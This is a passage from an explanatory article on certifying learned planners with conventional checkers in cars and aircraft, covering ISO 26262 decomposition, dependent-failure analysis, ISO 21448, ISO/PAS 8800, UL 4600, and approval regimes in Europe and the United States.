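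*Decomposition* lets engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant components with lower safety levels. A level D requirement can become two requirements at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one with no safety level, which the standard calls QM, for quality management. Each component must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the components must be sufficiently independent. If one performs the function and the other is a safety mechanism, the safety mechanism should normally have the higher level.

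This kind of decomposition suits a learned planner with a conventional checker. The checker would carry the full level D requirement to reject any trajectory that leads into a detected obstacle, and the planner could follow an ordinary development process. ARP4754B would require at least level C for the planner, but ISO 26262 has no equivalent minimum. Duplicating the same software generally does not justify decomposition, because a systematic mistake would affect both copies. Drawing sixteen samples from one network would probably not justify it either, for the same reason.

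Engineers test a claim that two components are independent with a dependent-failure analysis (DFA), which looks for causes that affect both components and failures that spread from one to the other. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source vehicle software project, includes shared information inputs. Its examples include configuration data, global variables and a message that one software function sends to several others. If a perception program sends the same list of objects to the planner and the checker, that list is a shared input. Basic software that reads a sensor and passes the data to both components is another.

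The developer can remove the dependency, for example by giving the checker its own sensor, or show that another safety measure controls it. Decomposition also leaves the targets for random hardware failures unchanged, so the level D targets still apply when two level B computers share a level D requirement.

### Missing a cyclist without a fault

A planner can miss a cyclist even when its processor, camera and code work as specified. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so this error falls mainly under ISO 21448, which covers the *safety of the intended functionality*. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual bicycle, then reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

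ISO 21448 has no integrity levels to divide between components. A developer might therefore satisfy ISO 26262's decomposition rules for computer faults and still have no argument that at least one of the planner and checker will detect a cyclist. That argument needs evidence from the relevant scenes, including how often both fail together. A selector therefore needs a safety case under both standards.

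ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the ideas of both standards to AI. It covers the choice of data, training, evaluation and monitoring after release, and it requires a structured argument that the AI is safe enough for its task. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard needs.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is organised around the safety case. It does not prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate. A developer could use best-of-N with any selector but would have to support every claim in the safety case, including any claim that two components fail independently. UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment of the safety case.

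An outside assessor can examine things that a company does not publish. For example, an assessor with access to the design of Aurora's trucks could establish whether the proposing and ranking stages share perception software. Without that access, an assessor who sees only the structure of the argument can find missing steps but can't tell whether the joint-failure data are sound.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

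The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 let authorities examine claims of independence before an automated vehicle goes on sale. Under *type approval*, which European countries and Japan use, a manufacturer submits a vehicle type to an authority and may sell it only after approval. The authority bases its decision partly on the manufacturer's safety case and the audit of its safety processes. It could refuse approval if the manufacturer claimed that a planner and checker were independent when both used the same object list.

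The United States uses *self-certification*. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does not approve each type beforehand. It can investigate defects and require recalls after vehicles are on the road. States can add conditions, such as permits for driverless operation.

The UN rules accommodate both systems through two international agreements. Under one, participating countries recognise type approvals, while the other lets countries such as the United States write agreed technical requirements into their own law. UN adoption alone does not bind American manufacturers to the rules.

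For a selector, European and American rules differ in when someone outside the company must examine the evidence. A European authority can question a common-mode failure before the first sale, while an American regulator may first learn about it from a crash report. A company can still commission an outside assessment much earlier.

### Do the rules require too much?

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all possible applicants. They object mainly to duplicated work, arguing that if Europe and the United States require different evidence for the same learned component, the extra cost could prevent its use. They want the authorities to accept each other's findings, run joint trial projects and recognise a common standard.

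Some traditional evidence is also of little use to an authority assessing a neural network. One example is structural coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests have run. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can cover a neural network completely, because every input exercises all of its neurons to some degree. Requiring more of this evidence would add cost without showing whether the network misses a particular obstacle.

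A more direct objection is that the limit at level C applies however well a component performs. EASA accepts that some AI applications could improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot. If a network detected power lines that helicopter pilots often miss, delaying it could lead to deaths. But the developer could first offer it as a warning system at a lower level, as Collins did with its cruising altitudes, and keep the pilot in control. The limit does the most harm where the aircraft must act before a person can.

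Applicants could also point out that the authorities already accept some risk of mistakes shared between components in conventional flight controls, so requiring perfect independence would be stricter than what existing aircraft meet. But developers of those controls also use level A methods to reduce mistakes in each component. Nobody has yet agreed on equivalent methods for neural networks, so an applicant would be asking for the same tolerance with weaker evidence about the parts.

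The lack of a fixed pass mark is harder to defend, because a company may have to choose its sensors and architecture before it knows how much independence will be enough. The Certification Management Team calls its assessment inherently subjective and advises applicants to consult the authority early. A fixed correlation limit would not solve the problem, though, because no practical test could verify a strict limit and a lenient one would allow too many joint failures.

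Airbus, itself an applicant, agreed in comments published in EASA's *Appendix 1 to ED Decision 2017/015/R* (2017) that the rigour of a component's development should match the severity of the failures it contributes to. EASA reports that the existing requirements have led some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Adding a conventional checker is a smaller change because the developer can keep the learned planner.
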